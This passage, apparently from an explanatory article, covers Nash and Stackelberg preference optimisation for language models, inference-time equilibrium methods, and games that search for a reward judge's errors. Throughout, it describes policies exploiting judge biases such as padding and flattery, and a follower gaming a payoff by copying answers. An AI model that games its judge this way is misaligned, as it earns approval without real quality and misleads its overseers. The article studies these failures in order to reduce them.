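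In a larger experiment by Pásztor and colleagues, the follower won more votes than the leader on outside tests but followed instructions less reliably. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with a 70-billion-parameter judge. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, the leader improved from 67.5% to 71.7%, but the follower scored 61.9%. Training didn't cause that deficit, since the untrained model scored 59.9% when asked to revise an answer.

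### Finding an equilibrium without training

The distance between a policy and the equilibrium has a standard measure, the duality gap:

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂).

In a symmetric game, the gap is twice the best rival's win rate, minus 1. A policy that loses to its best rival 60% of the time has a gap of 0.2, and an equilibrium policy has a gap of zero. Cai and colleagues describe a policy with a small gap as "only weakly exploitable in the induced preference game". They mean that no rival can beat it by much, but the policy may still be exploiting the judge. Suppose the judge prefers padded answers to plain ones 60% of the time, while an unbiased judge prefers the plain ones 60% of the time. A policy that always pads then has a gap of zero under the first judge and 0.2 under the second.

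In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) look for an equilibrium while the model is answering, without changing its parameters. Their Best-of-Nash method draws N answers from the reference policy, has the judge compare every pair, calculates the equilibrium of that small game and samples an answer from it. A second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the exact calculation with a series of small updates.

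The duality gap is defined by people's true preferences, although the method uses only an imperfect judge. With enough samples, the gap for Best-of-Nash is at most 3 · ε · C. The judge's error ε is the root mean square difference between its probabilities and the true ones, over pairs of answers drawn from the reference. The coverage term C is 1 divided by the reference's probability for its rarest possible answer. With ten equally likely answers and an error of one percentage point, the bound is 0.3, so no rival beats Best-of-Nash more than 65% of the time. A real language model can write so many answers that C is enormous. The bound is then uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible gap.

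A better algorithm can't improve much on this, because Hosseini and colleagues prove that the gap is at least ε · C / (2√2) in some cases. In their construction, the judge's error falls entirely on the comparison that decides the equilibrium. Suppose there are 20 equally likely answers, and the judge estimates that the first beats each of the others 60% of the time. The first answer actually beats the second only 40% of the time, and the judge is right about every other pair. Its average error is only 1.4 percentage points, but it ranks the wrong answer first. An algorithm can't detect this from the judge's verdicts, which would be the same if the first answer actually beat the second 80% of the time.

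With a scalar reward, the best possible guarantee grows only with the square root of coverage, and only the coverage of the comparison policy matters. Poor coverage therefore hurts more in the general game.

The methods performed well in tests judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It compared answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with reference answers from each dataset, using 100 prompts per dataset and seeing each pair in both orders.

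| Method | Summaries (TLDR) | General requests (HelpSteer2) | Instructions (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

Best-of-Nash used 64 samples and 2,016 comparisons per prompt. On summaries, it scored similarly to the same model after DPO. These are raw win rates, so they could reflect any preference for length that the two judges share.

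Hosseini and colleagues warn that their methods may inherit the judge's biases and can't recover good answers that the reference almost never gives. The second limit also protects against exploits that never appear among the samples, but padding and flattery are too common for that to help much.

Training can target the comparisons that a judge has barely learned. The method in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) trains opponents to expose poorly covered parts of the game, then samples answers from those opponents. The paper describes learning an equilibrium as much harder than maximising a reward, because the policy has to perform well against opponents that adapt.

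### Searching for the judges' mistakes

Formenti and colleagues use competition to find a judge's errors. In their ensemble-variance game, several preference models judge each pair, and the payoff is the variance of their predicted probabilities. The leader writes an answer meant to keep disagreement low. The follower reads it and writes an alternative to make the judges disagree as much as possible. People could then label the pairs with the most disagreement, and developers could retrain the judges on those labels.

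Both players adapt so that the follower can't specialise in a fixed leader's quirks. A follower trained against a fixed leader satisfied all the instructions in 28% of IFEval prompts, compared with 35% for one trained against a leader that also adapted.

The choice of payoff also affects how well the game resists exploits. Closeness of the judges' average to 50% identified errors better than variance did, but a follower could maximise it by copying the leader's answer, since every judge gives identical answers 50%. Copying doesn't work when the payoff is variance, because a copy's variance is zero.

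Formenti and colleagues trained five judges on separate sets of prompts labeled by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also served as the standard for accuracy. Where the judges disagreed least, their average verdict matched the standard 92.0% of the time. In the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed most, it matched only 59.4% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but a limited one, because that tenth contained only about a sixth of all the errors.

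They then trained a leader and a follower with 1.5 billion parameters each. A pair counted as a candidate if its variance was high enough to rank in the top tenth of pairs from the untrained models.

| Measure | Untrained pair of models | Trained pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates, as a share of all pairs | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Candidates that were confirmed errors, as a share of all pairs | 4.4% | 9.6% |
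| Errors among all pairs | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The search more than doubled the number of flagged errors per generated pair, but it may not reduce the number of human labels needed. About 30% of the trained models' candidates were errors, compared with roughly 44% implied by the untrained models' figures. Even among randomly chosen pairs from the untrained models, 34% were errors. When labels cost more than generated text, a developer might do better to generate many ordinary answers and label the pairs with the most disagreement. The trained search could still be worthwhile if it finds errors that later training would exploit. Formenti and colleagues have not tested that, or whether retraining on the labelled errors makes the judges more robust.

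The leader was useful in its own right. Its training rewarded only low disagreement, but DeepSeek still preferred the leader's answers to those of a Nash-trained model 54.9% of the time, and the leader tied with a Stackelberg leader trained to win votes. However, it had 500 training updates, and the other two had 63.

The game misses exploits that rely on a bias the judges share. Suppose five judges give a padded answer a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% chance of beating a plain one. The variance is 0.02, which is high for this experiment, though on average the judges have no preference. If all five give the padded answer 70%, the variance is zero. The follower gains nothing by producing that pair, even though it reveals the more serious exploit. The leader may also learn to pad, since padding would safely avoid disagreement.

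Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that judges may agree on a wrong preference. Their five judges started from the same language model and learned from the same source of labels, which makes shared errors likely. Even in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, the judges were wrong 8% of the time. DeepSeek's votes are the standard, so its own biases don't count as errors. Judges built from different models and trained on different raters would probably share fewer biases. Developers could also have people label a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree.
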